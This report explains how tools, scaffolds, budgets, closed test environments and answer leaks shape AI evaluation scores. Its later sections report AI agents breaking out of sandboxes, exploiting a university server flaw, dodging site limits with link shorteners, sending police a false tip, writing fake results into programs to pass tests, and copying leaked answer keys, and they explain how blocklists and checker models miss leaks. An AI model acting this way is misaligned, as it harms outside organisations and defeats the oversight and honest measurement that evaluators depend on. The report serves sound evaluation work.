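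A newer model can also improve by using fewer tokens instead of scoring higher. Mythos Preview's best BrowseComp score was only 3.2 points above Opus 4.6's, but the model used 226,000 tokens per task, compared with 1.11 million for Opus 4.6. Anthropic considered scores on the benchmark close to their limit with these tools, so comparing scores alone would miss most of the improvement in how the model searched.

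For some kinds of access, stronger models still gain as much as weaker ones, or more. On BrowseComp, using several agents removed a larger share of failures for Mythos 5 than for Opus 4.8. In AGENTIDEABENCH, stronger models gained more from searching the literature. On the harder GAIA questions, Opus 4.7 gained as much from a change of scaffold and tools as the much weaker Haiku 4.5.

Longer time limits can also help a stronger model more. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with its original time limits, and then with four-hour limits and corrections to some tasks. Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Mythos Preview, the newer model, gained more despite its higher starting score, both in points and in log-odds (0.94 compared with 0.35), and its lead grew from 13.7 to 16.8 points. The two models used different scaffolds, and the longer limits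 came with the corrections, so the difference in gains isn't purely an effect of time.

### Dividing the credit between the model and its tools

When both a model and its tools improve, people often ask how much of the progress came from each. The answer can depend on which change they count first. Suppose an old model and a new one take the same test, with these invented scores:

| | Without tools | With tools | Tool gain |
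|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| New model | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Gain from the new model | 20 points | 10 points | |

The score rises 30 points, from 30% for the old model without tools to 60% for the new model with them. Adding tools first raises the score to 50%, so tools get credit for 20 points and the new model for 10. Replacing the model first also raises it to 50%, so the new model gets credit for 20 points and tools for 10.

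Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the benefits of the model and the tools overlap. The size of the overlap is the *interaction*, the difference between the two models' tool gains:

$$(60-50) - (50-30) = -10 \text{ points}$$

If the interaction were zero, the order wouldn't matter. Here, 10 points could be credited to either the model or the tools, because either alone could have provided them. Averaging the results from the two orders credits each with 15 points, which is a reasonable way to divide the gain but doesn't correspond to any change a developer made.

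The published scores show the same problem. Opus 4.6 without tools scored 40.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Mythos Preview with tools scored 64.7%, which is 24.7 points higher. Adding tools accounts for 13.1 of those points if it is done first, on Opus 4.6, but only 7.9 if the model is changed first.

The most useful order depends on the decision. In the invented example, the 20-point gain is the relevant one for a company that has the old model and can't afford a new one, while the 10-point gain is relevant for a company that already has the new model. Reporting all four scores shows progress between generations more clearly than choosing one way to divide the credit.

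### An experiment that could identify the cause

The four scores show whether the tool gain shrank, but not why. To find out, researchers would need to run a crossed experiment, testing both models under every relevant set of conditions. They would give both models the same questions, token budget and stored copy of the web, and save the result for each question.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
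|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on the benchmark | Rescore both models on questions that experts have checked and corrected | The new model's tool gain becomes closer to the old model's |
| Skills that moved into the model | Compare results on each question | Without tools, the new model solves many questions that the old one solved only with them |
| A lagging scaffold | Run both models in an old scaffold and in one built for the new model | The new model gains much more in its own scaffold |
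| A stricter blocklist | Run the old model with the old and new blocklists | Its tool gain falls with the new list |

The scaffold comparison could completely change the conclusion from the invented example. Suppose the scores with tools came from a scaffold built for the old model, and researchers then tested both models in a newer one:

| | No tools | Tools in the old scaffold | Tools in the new scaffold |
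|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 50% | 52% |
| New model | 50% | 60% | 72% |

In the old scaffold, tools add 20 points to the old model's score and 10 to the new model's. In the new scaffold, they add 22 points to each. The apparent decline would have come from testing the new model in a scaffold that didn't suit it. If the new model had scored only 62% in the new scaffold, the old scaffold would explain very little of the decline.

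There may be more than one cause, and different causes can produce the same result. For example, a newer model could solve more questions without tools because it reasons better or because it has memorised leaked answers. Testing both models on questions written after they finished training would help to separate these two explanations.

The experiment would also need many questions. If each of the four scores in the first invented example came from 100 separate questions, the standard error of the 10-point interaction would be about 10 points. With 2,500 questions for each score, it would be about 2 points. Giving both models the same questions with and without tools would usually reduce the standard error further.

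Researchers also have to run the experiment while both models are still available. Anthropic could not grade the DRACO research benchmark with its original grader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, because that model was no longer available. If an older model became unavailable in the same way, researchers could not measure how much a newer scaffold would have helped it.

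## Deciding what access to give in a closed test environment

A closed test environment can provide the stored copy of the web, fixed budget and unchanging software needed to compare an old model fairly with a new one. It can also protect people outside the test. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. However, a closed environment also requires testers to remove or imitate much of what a system would use in practice, and each of these choices can change the score.

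### What the test is for

Evaluators should decide why they are running a test before they design it, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

A test of expected use should copy the access that users will have. If a bank plans to give an assistant its policy documents but no web search, it can't rely on a score with web search to predict how the assistant will perform. A test of the most a system could do should provide every useful tool, try several scaffolds and take the best result. On the harder GAIA questions, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in one scaffold than in another with different tools. The higher score is closer to the most the model can do, but a company that will use the weaker scaffold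 needs the lower score.

The best score among several scaffolds partly reflects luck, so it tends to be too high. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. The International Network's guide also warns that elicitation can overfit. Even with a careful choice, the result covers only the scaffolds that were tried, and another might score higher.

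The guide says that testers comparing models should always mark the answers in the same way. It is less strict about prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may bring out little of what another can do. If each model gets its own prompt, the tester should put similar effort into each, or the comparison will partly measure differences in prompt quality.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capability

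In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research introduced three terms for how access affects what a system can do. The definitions of these terms depend on a system's *available affordances*, the resources and opportunities in its environment. These are roughly its access conditions.

A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it could do with the affordances it has now. Its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its current position. For instance, if GPT-4 fails to add two six-digit numbers but has web access and could find an online calculator, adding them is a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

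The table applies the terms to one model in two environments.

| Capability | Without network access | With network access |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Read the files and run the programs already there | Also search the web |
| Reachable | Also use programs it can write itself | Also use software it can download and services it can find online |
| Absolute | The same in both | The same in both |

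Testers choose the contextual capabilities when they decide what to put in the environment. They have less control over the reachable capabilities, which depend on what the agent discovers. If a tester removes the web browser but leaves a connected package installer, the agent still has network access. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

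In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two US security agencies published practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise giving agents the fewest permissions they need, using infrastructure only once, and routing traffic through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved addresses. They also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit setup mistakes.

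No test can measure absolute capability, because that would require trying every possible set of affordances. The concept is also awkward when an affordance is another model, since Orchestrator-8B, the small model that could call GPT-5, would seem to have nearly all of GPT-5's abilities among its absolute capabilities. Contextual capability is easier to report because a tester can list the affordances.

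### Closed substitutes for tools, people and models

A closed environment can imitate most kinds of access, but an imitation can make a task easier or harder than the original.

| Ordinary access | Closed substitute | What can raise the score | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web search | Fixed collection of documents | Fewer irrelevant pages, and evidence that is sure to be there | Missing pages or a weaker search engine |
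| Outside services | Copies on the tester's own machines | No outages, logins or rate limits | Missing features, data or software |
| People | Another model playing the user | Patient users who explain themselves clearly | Users who contradict their instructions |
| Other agents | Fixed versions | Opponents that never adapt | Partners that fall behind current versions |
| A larger model | One fixed version with a token limit | More help than users will have | A weaker helper or too low a limit |

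Of the substitutes for live tools, the one for web search is the best documented. BrowseComp originally used live search, which changes over time and has inner workings that researchers can't inspect. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of documents, so every system searches the same material and researchers can separate the effect of the search engine from that of the model. According to *CORE* (2026), BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and 100,195 documents. Some documents support the answers, and others are *hard negatives*, which look relevant but don't answer the question.

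A fixed document collection makes small improvements easier to detect. In *CAFE* (2026), extra training raised a small Qwen model's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.4% to 7.7%. If the test used all 830 questions, that is 27 more correct answers. With live search, a change in the search engine between the two runs could have produced a difference that large.

But the collection has only about 120 documents for each question, and its makers put the evidence there, so finding an answer in it is probably easier than finding one on the web. *CORE* also uses a version of the benchmark that pairs the same questions with ClimbMix, a web collection of 553 million documents, about 5,500 times as many as in the first collection. ClimbMix's makers built it independently of the benchmark, which makes the search more realistic, but some of the evidence may not be there. A failure could mean that the model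 searched badly or that the evidence was missing.

Giving the model the supporting documents directly helps separate search failures from other failures. Suppose a model scores 45% when it has to search and 80% with the documents in its prompt. Better search could add up to about 35 points, while the other 20 points of failures come from something else, such as poor reasoning or a faulty question. Jimenez and colleagues made a similar comparison when they gave Claude 2 the files that programmers had edited.

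With local copies of outside services, an agent can delete a database or place a thousand orders without harming anyone, and the tester can reset everything before the next run. The most common problem is probably that the environment lacks something the agent needs. An agent that tries to install a standard code library will fail if the environment has no copy, though a user could download it in seconds. Testers can log every request the environment refuses and check which would have worked in ordinary use. If many would have, the score underestimates how well the system would perform in its expected use.

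Simulated users need testing too, since the choice of simulator changed one team's score in Yang and Shi's customer-service experiment. Running part of a test with two simulators shows how much the score depends on this choice. People can also read a sample of the conversations and count how many the simulator ended too soon or gave wrong information in. Neither check shows how the agent would do with an angry or confused customer, unless the tester writes such customers into the tasks.

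If a test includes other agents, the tester should *pin* them, which means using the same version in every run. Otherwise, an update to a subagent could look like progress in the orchestrator. Pinning works only while that version is available, so open-weight models that testers can store themselves are safer for a series of tests that will last for years. When the other agent is an opponent, such as an automated defender, elicitation may find a weakness in the pinned version, and the score would then overstate how well the system would do against an opponent that learns.

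A larger model usually runs on its developer's servers, outside the closed environment. The tester can connect the two through a gateway, a program that passes requests to one version of the model, counts the tokens used and stops at a limit. The gateway should also record how many tasks involved a call to the larger model. The choice of larger model can greatly affect the score, as it did for Orchestrator-8B, so the tester should report which one was used, along with the small model's score without it.

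Several of these biases can occur together, and they won't necessarily cancel out. The most direct check is to run the same model on the same tasks in open and closed conditions. With 50 tasks in each condition, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 10 percentage points, so a trial this small would detect only a large bias. An open run may be unacceptable for dangerous tasks, in which case the tester has to argue for the likely direction of each bias without measuring it.

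### Choosing a budget

To test expected use, the tester should set the budget at what users will pay for, even if the score would keep rising with a larger one. If the aim is to measure the most a system can do, the tester should raise the budget until the score stops rising. Two simple counts from the pilot runs help check this.

One is the number of runs that reached the limit without succeeding. Let *S*(*B*) be the score at budget *B*, and *u* the share of all runs that the limit cut off. With the same scaffold and an unlimited budget, the score *S*<sub>max</sub> would lie in this range:

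$$S(B) \;\le\; S_{\text{max}} \;\le\; S(B) + u$$

Suppose 60% of runs succeed, 25% end with a wrong answer and 15% run out of tokens, and that the agent wouldn't change its approach if it had more tokens. A higher token limit could then raise the score to 75% at most, because the runs that ended before the limit would end the same way. If no run reaches the limit, raising it won't help, but a scaffold that stops the agent from giving up early might.

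The other count is the number of runs that first succeeded in the second half of the budget. If none of *n* independent runs did, the true share is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Sixty such runs can therefore rule out a gain of more than 5 percentage points from the last doubling, and 300 can rule out a gain of more than 1 point. Repeated runs of one task give less information than the same number of runs on separate tasks. Even if the last doubling added nothing, the next one might, particularly if the benchmark has a few very long tasks.

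If the money runs out while the score is still rising, the tester can publish the capability curve and describe the last point as a lower bound on the system's capability. The tester may be able to free up some money by stopping early on tasks whose results are already clear. AISI's open-source tool *optstop* keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

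### Telling a broken tool from a weak model

Before testing a model, the tester can run each task's reference solution with the same tools, permissions and network that the model will have. If the solution fails, something is wrong with the task or the environment. This check covers only the tools the reference solution uses, and a model may reasonably use others. So it also helps to send every tool a few requests with known results, before the test and at intervals during it.

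When a tool call fails, the tester can repeat the same call without the model. If the call is valid but fails again, or works only some of the time, the tool is at fault. If the call names a function that doesn't exist or leaves out a required value, the model probably made the mistake. Sometimes the tool's description causes the failure. The tester can check this by having a person try the same step with only the instructions and error messages that the model received. If the person can't do it either, the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability.

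Comparing models also helps. If every model fails a task with the same error, the environment is the likely cause. But a fault can affect only one developer's models, as the software defect in Starace's GAIA study did. Someone still has to read the records of what the agents did. These can be very long, and AISI has released two tools to help, Inspect Scout and Transect. Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the record.

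If a fault affects some of the tasks, the tester should repair it and rerun those tasks. If that is impossible, the tester can report two scores, one counting the affected runs as failures and one excluding them.

Successful runs need as much scrutiny as failed ones. Testers have a more obvious reason to investigate a surprising failure than a success, but if they fix only the faults that lower scores, their results will drift upward. Scores can be raised by a faulty checker that accepts wrong answers or a network mistake that lets an agent skip part of the task. A network mistake of this kind affected one of the most important cyber tests of 2026.

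### The Zero Energy cyber range

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. AISI's earlier ranges were small, undefended company networks with no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, and the model began with initial access. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

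AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The model's goal was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

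On December 1, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

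This result depended on the token budget. The 12 runs used a median of 73.1 million tokens, so at least six used that many or more. If the agent had worked the same way under a limit of 50 million tokens, the largest AISI used in its revised time horizons, it would have succeeded in at most six of the 12 runs.

The other conditions pull in different directions. The table compares each with what a real attacker might face.

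| Condition in Zero Energy | Comparison | Likely effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| No people or AI systems responding to the attack | A company with a security team | Raised it |
| Models' safeguards off | The public versions of the models | Raised it |
| Access to protected internal systems from the start | An attacker outside the network | Raised it |
| One Windows protection off, and updates only from before September 2026 | A fully protected, up-to-date network | Raised it |
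| Internet off | An attacker who can look things up | Probably lowered it |
| No real users, cloud services or leftover old systems | A typical company | Unclear |
| No human help | An attacker who guides the model | Lowered it |

The range's computers had automated protection, but nobody was watching for the attack. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which might give a security team time to notice and respond, but a test without such a team can't show whether it would. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security design. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

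Turning the safeguards off was the right choice for measuring what the models can do, but it means the result doesn't predict what an ordinary customer could get the public versions to do. Predicting that would require a separate test of the safeguards, including attempts to get around them.

A setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant them to reach only after a first stage of the attack, though they still had no login credentials. AISI said the test had begun from "a position of assumed compromise", a term for security tests that start inside a network. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the error increased the models' contextual capabilities without changing their absolute capabilities. The test did not measure whether GPT-6.2 Astra could get in from outside, although Engadget wrote that it "broke in on the first try".

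Repeating the test could not reveal this problem, because every run shared the same error. If the true success rate were below 78%, the chance of succeeding in all 12 runs would be less than 5%. The results are therefore strong evidence about this range with this starting position, but they provide no evidence about the intended starting position. At $168 each, another 12 runs would cost about $2,000 in tokens, or more if the full task takes longer. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

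The error matters less for comparing the models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed every time, the newer models were clearly better at this task, but that doesn't establish how large their lead is on other tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any challenges rated Elite, the top category.

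Engadget reports that AISI considers the Zero Energy results a minimum, because the models' unfamiliar behaviour suggests that they can do more. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance might improve the results. But the minimum applies only to this test environment, and the results could overstate how often the models would succeed in a real attack from outside on a well-defended company.

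### A record of the conditions

A reader can make these distinctions only if the tester publishes the conditions. Official guidance on what to publish is recent. NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results. The International Network's guide builds on that draft. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, check automatic marking against human judgements, and record each change they make to improve the test, with the reason and the effect.

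The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also calls for suitable controls and baselines, and for an analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty, in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). No single format will suit every test. Under another NIST draft, AI 200-2, each organisation builds its assessment from its own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

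The International Network's guide leaves the details of scaffolds and sandboxes to other documents, including NIST's draft, so a record of an agent test needs more entries than the guide lists. The example below is for an invented test of an insurance company's assistant.

| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how often the assistant will resolve customers' requests in ordinary use |
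| Scope | Routine requests in English; no complaints or suspected fraud |
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting; the developer's safeguards on |
| Scaffold | The company's own, version 2.3; full prompt in an appendix |
| Search | 40,000 pages from the company's help site, as of 1 November 2026; no live web |
| Services and permissions | Local claims database with 5,000 invented customers; the agent can edit claims but not make payments |
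| Users | One fixed version of another model; staff found simulator errors in 4 of 100 conversations |
| Other agents | None |
| Larger model | One call per task, up to 2,000 output tokens; the agent used it on 18% of tasks |
| Budget | 200,000 tokens per run, including the larger model's; 12 runs failed at the limit, so more tokens could add at most 1.3 points |
| Tasks and runs | 300 tasks with three runs each |
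| Marking | Automatic check of the final database; staff agreed with 97 of 100 marks |
| Baseline | Human staff resolved 84% of the same requests with the same database |
| Result | 633 of 891 completed runs, or 71% (95% confidence interval 66% to 76%); 62% without the larger model |
| Lost runs | 9, when the local database crashed; 70% if they count as failures |
| Changes during testing | One new prompt after a pilot on 30 other tasks, to stop the agent from closing requests early; the pilot score rose from 18 to 21 tasks |
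| Known differences from ordinary use | Simulated customers are more patient and the database is never slow, so the score is probably too high |

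## When answers or outside help leak into a closed test

A system may have had more access during a test than the tester intended and recorded. Its search tool may have returned the benchmark's answer key, or its working folder may have held another agent's finished solution. *Contamination* means that a test answer reached the system through training data, search results or shared files, so the score no longer measures the system's ability.

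Contamination through search is hard to prevent because the same tool can find both evidence and the test's answers. If GPT-4's search for the moth specimens had returned a page of GAIA answers instead of the museum catalogue, GPT-4 would have got the same mark.

### Agents that found the answer key

AssistantBench has agents do research on the live web, where its answers are available. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports eight cases in which an agent came across an official answer, either in the dataset's files on Hugging Face or in a paper on a preprint server.

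The researchers searched 1,634 logs from three benchmarks, so the eight cases are about 0.5% of the total and a larger share of the AssistantBench logs. The true number is probably higher. Language models flagged suspicious logs, and the researchers checked a sample of those by hand, which shows how often a flag was a false alarm. To estimate how many leaks the models missed, the researchers would also have had to read some unflagged logs.

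Some agents on CORE-Bench and SciCode raised their scores by writing plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests, without having found any answers. The customer-service scaffold with benchmark examples in its prompt was a bigger problem because every agent that used it received the examples, while a leak on the web affects only the runs in which an agent finds it. The team discovered this fault after paying for the runs.

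### One agent and several on BrowseComp

In March 2026, Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results with an improved method for detecting leaked answers. It corrected the single-agent and multi-agent scores in different ways. The question counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1,063 of 1,266 (83.97%) | 1,099 of 1,266 (86.81%) |
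| Cases found | 3 | 11 |
| Correction | Marked all 3 wrong | Blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions; 8 were still correct |
| New score | 1,060 of 1,266 (83.73%) | 1,096 of 1,266 (86.57%) |

The team seems to have met the problem more than three times as often, possibly because its subagents ran more searches and each search is another chance to find a leaked answer. But the two counts may not be comparable. The single agent's three cases are only those that the original check missed. The team's 11 had also counted as correct until then, either because the original check missed them too or because Anthropic had not applied it to the team. If Anthropic had not applied it, a fair comparison would also include any leaks that the check had already caught for the single agent. Even if the counts are comparable, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

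The known leaks don't explain the team's higher score, because its lead was 2.8 points both before and after the corrections. Even if Anthropic had marked all 11 of the team's cases wrong, the team would have scored 85.94% and led by 2.2 points. Neither check can rule out further leaks, and Anthropic notes in its later card for Claude Mythos Preview that some BrowseComp answers have leaked online with "no easy way to identify them".

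### Files left by earlier agents

Agents can also leave answers for each other. Suppose an agent solves a task in 20% of attempts, and a tester runs ten attempts one after another without clearing the working folder. If each agent can recognise and copy a successful solution left by an earlier one, the second attempt succeeds 36% of the time and the tenth 89%. The average success rate over all ten is 64%, though no agent has become better at the task. Testers can check for this by comparing the success rates of earlier and later attempts.

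Sharing files is legitimate when it is part of the system under test. In Anthropic's multi-agent version of ProgramBench, for example, five agents exchange code while they work on the same task. The score is the team's, so it would be wrong to report it as the average of five independent attempts. To keep attempts independent, the tester needs to start each one in a new environment and delete the old one, including any stored search results.

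### Blocked sites and a second reader

Anthropic's main safeguards for Humanity's Last Exam are a blocklist and a second model that checks the transcripts. The blocklist Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 was a list of text strings, and the software blocked any web address that contained one of them, ignoring slashes and capitalization.

This method blocks every page of a listed site but can miss a copy of the site at another address. The list had only 27 entries in February 2026, and several of the entries Anthropic added by September were for copies of Hugging Face, which the first list already blocked. The method can also block unrelated pages. For example, the February entry "last-exam" would block a student's blog post if its address ended in "my-last-exam".

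Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked Opus 4.6's transcripts. People at Anthropic then read every transcript it flagged and scored the confirmed cases as wrong. An improved check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

The second model can catch a leak at an address that nobody thought to block, and the tester can then block it. This check can't reliably detect answers the tested model memorised in training, because the transcript may show no visit to a suspicious page.

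### How regrading moves a score

Suppose a model answers 1,625 of the exam's 2,500 questions correctly with tools, for a score of 65.0%. It copied 50 of those answers from leaked sources, but could have solved 20 of the 50 without them. Its score without leaks would therefore be 1,595 out of 2,500, or 63.8%.

A second model flags 45 transcripts. Forty contain real leaks, 16 of them on questions the tested model could have solved anyway. The other five are false alarms. The second model also misses ten other leaks. The table shows how the score depends on what the tester does next.

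| Treatment | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | 1,625 | 65.0% |
| Mark all 45 flagged answers wrong | 1,580 | 63.2% |
| Check the flags and mark the 40 real cases wrong | 1,585 | 63.4% |
| Check the flags and rerun the 40 without the leaks | 1,601 | 64.0% |
| True score without leaks | 1,595 | 63.8% |

Checking the flags restores the five answers lost to false alarms. Marking the confirmed cases wrong still makes the score too low, because the model loses credit for questions it could have solved without the leaks. Rerunning those questions instead avoids this but leaves the score slightly too high because of the ten missed leaks. In the real BrowseComp reruns, the agents solved 8 of the 11 questions without the leaks. If that rate is typical, marking cases wrong removes far more credit than the leaks had added.

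These corrections are small compared with the score but can be large compared with the tool gain. If the model in the example scores 59.0% without tools, its tool gain falls by more than a quarter, from 6.0 points to 4.4, when the tester marks the 40 cases wrong.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

A second reviewer working independently can help estimate the number of missed leaks. If the reviewers confirm *n*₁ and *n*₂ leaks, and *m* of these are the same, the total is roughly

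$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 leaks and the second finds 35, including 28 of the first reviewer's 40, or 70%. If the second reviewer catches 70% of all leaks, there are about 50 in total. Together, the reviewers have found 47, so about three remain. The estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same kinds of leak, which is likely when the reviewers are models from the same developer.

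Reviewers also have to decide how much evidence they need before they flag a case. A lower cutoff catches more leaks but produces more false alarms. Anthropic tried cutoffs across the whole range when it tested whether Claude Mythos Preview had memorised solutions to three versions of SWE-bench. An automated auditor estimated the probability that each solution came from memory, and Anthropic recalculated the scores without the problems above each cutoff.

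Anthropic chose a cutoff of 0.7 to miss few cases. At that cutoff, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each version, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, from original leads of 9.5 to 24.4 points. This is good evidence that its lead didn't depend on the choice of cutoff. However, a memorised solution that looked original to the auditor could still pass the filter at nearly any cutoff.

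### Unintended actions on real websites

Live web access can also let a model do things the tester never intended. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including sites belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given.

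In one evaluation, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview used a security flaw to finish its calculations on the university's server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data that a local government normally charges for. A grader that checked only the final answers could have given full credit in both cases. The results would then show some skill at getting past restrictions, but not necessarily the skill being tested.

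Other cases had effects outside the test. On July 18, while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The department's system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic did not discover it until September 28, a delay the department called unacceptable. With a delay that long, a developer could publish a score before learning what happened in the runs behind it.

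Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also stopped running some public evaluations or moved them offline. In a test, Anthropic's new detection tools blocked all the reported cases, but this is only weak evidence that they would catch new ones, since Anthropic already knew about these cases.

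Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the July incidents, in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It also notes that OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

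### What closing the network costs

Without a network connection, a model can't find leaked answers online or send a false tip to the police. It also can't search the web, so a test of web research measures only what the model already knows and can work out. On Humanity's Last Exam, cutting off network access would remove the legitimate gain from search along with the leaks. Testers can isolate the model fully or use one of two compromises.

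| Access | Leaks that can remain | What the test can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Memorised answers, leftover files and setup mistakes | Search on the open web |
| Recorded copy of the web | Memorised answers, and answers on the recorded pages | Finding pages outside the copy or using live services |
| Filtered live access | Memorised answers, and leaks that the filter doesn't recognise | Use of legitimate sources on blocked sites |

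Full isolation has few drawbacks when the task doesn't depend on outside information. ProgramBench, for example, gives agents a program and its documentation, and forbids internet access. Isolation can also work for some web tasks. WebArena runs its own online shop and other sites, so an agent can submit forms without affecting a real business.

The tester still has to make sure that the environment is closed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left an evaluation environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a wider review of internal evaluations found several setup mistakes that models had used, though none led to outside systems being compromised. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts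 to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

A setup mistake that gives models unintended access can distort comparisons because some models use that access more than others. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

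Suppose a mistake leaves the answers to 10% of a benchmark's tasks within reach, and both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would fail half of those tasks without help. At the rates above, the mistake would add about 2 points to Mythos 5's score and 0.2 to Mythos 5.2's, so the newer model's improvement would look almost 2 points smaller than it was. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, while ordinary tests usually do.

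If the tester uses a recorded copy of the web, they can search its pages for the wording of the questions and delete any pages that contain the answers before any model takes the test. Unlike a blocklist, this search finds copies of the questions at unfamiliar addresses, though it may miss a page that paraphrases a question. A recorded copy is also the best choice for comparing search ability over time, but useful pages may be missing from it.

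The tester should also cut the live connection, so that a page missing from the copy produces an error. In one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, an unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it.

Filtered access comes closest to ordinary use because the model can still search the live web. But the filter's designers have to anticipate ways a model might get around it. Search Engine Journal reports that several Claude models used link-shortening services to bypass Anthropic's limits on the length of web addresses. Changes to the filter also make scores from different dates harder to compare.

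Testers can run the same questions with filtered access and with a recorded copy to help find the flaws in each. If a model answers a question correctly only with filtered access, the tester can read that transcript to see whether it found a leaked answer or a useful page that the copy lacked. If results differed on 4% of the questions in a 2,500-question exam, the tester would have 100 transcripts to read. Some differences would be due to chance, so repeating each run would help identify which transcripts are worth reading.

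Another option is to change the questions so that the leaked answers are wrong. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, the chart-reading test, after finding most of its questions and answers in the training data. Researchers altered 100 questions or images, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered versions than on the originals, so memorised answers probably contributed little to their scores. However, the altered versions may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small benefit from memorisation.

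The same method would work for answers leaked through search. A model that copied the published answer to the original question would get the altered one wrong, so the tester could leave the network open and still measure search. The tester would have to keep the altered questions private and about as hard as the originals. That isn't always possible. Anthropic left another image benchmark, MMMU-Pro, out of its report on Mythos Preview because many of its images were in the training data and too few of its questions had suitable variants.

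## Allowing for access that a model gains after testing

Claude Haiku 4.5's score on BrowseComp roughly doubled when it could call Claude Opus 4.6 for advice. No test at Haiku's release could have included Opus 4.6, because Anthropic released it some months later. Even a well-run test measures only the system available at the time, so its result goes out of date as tools, scaffolds and partner models improve, even if the model's weights stay fixed.

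### Compute-equivalent gain

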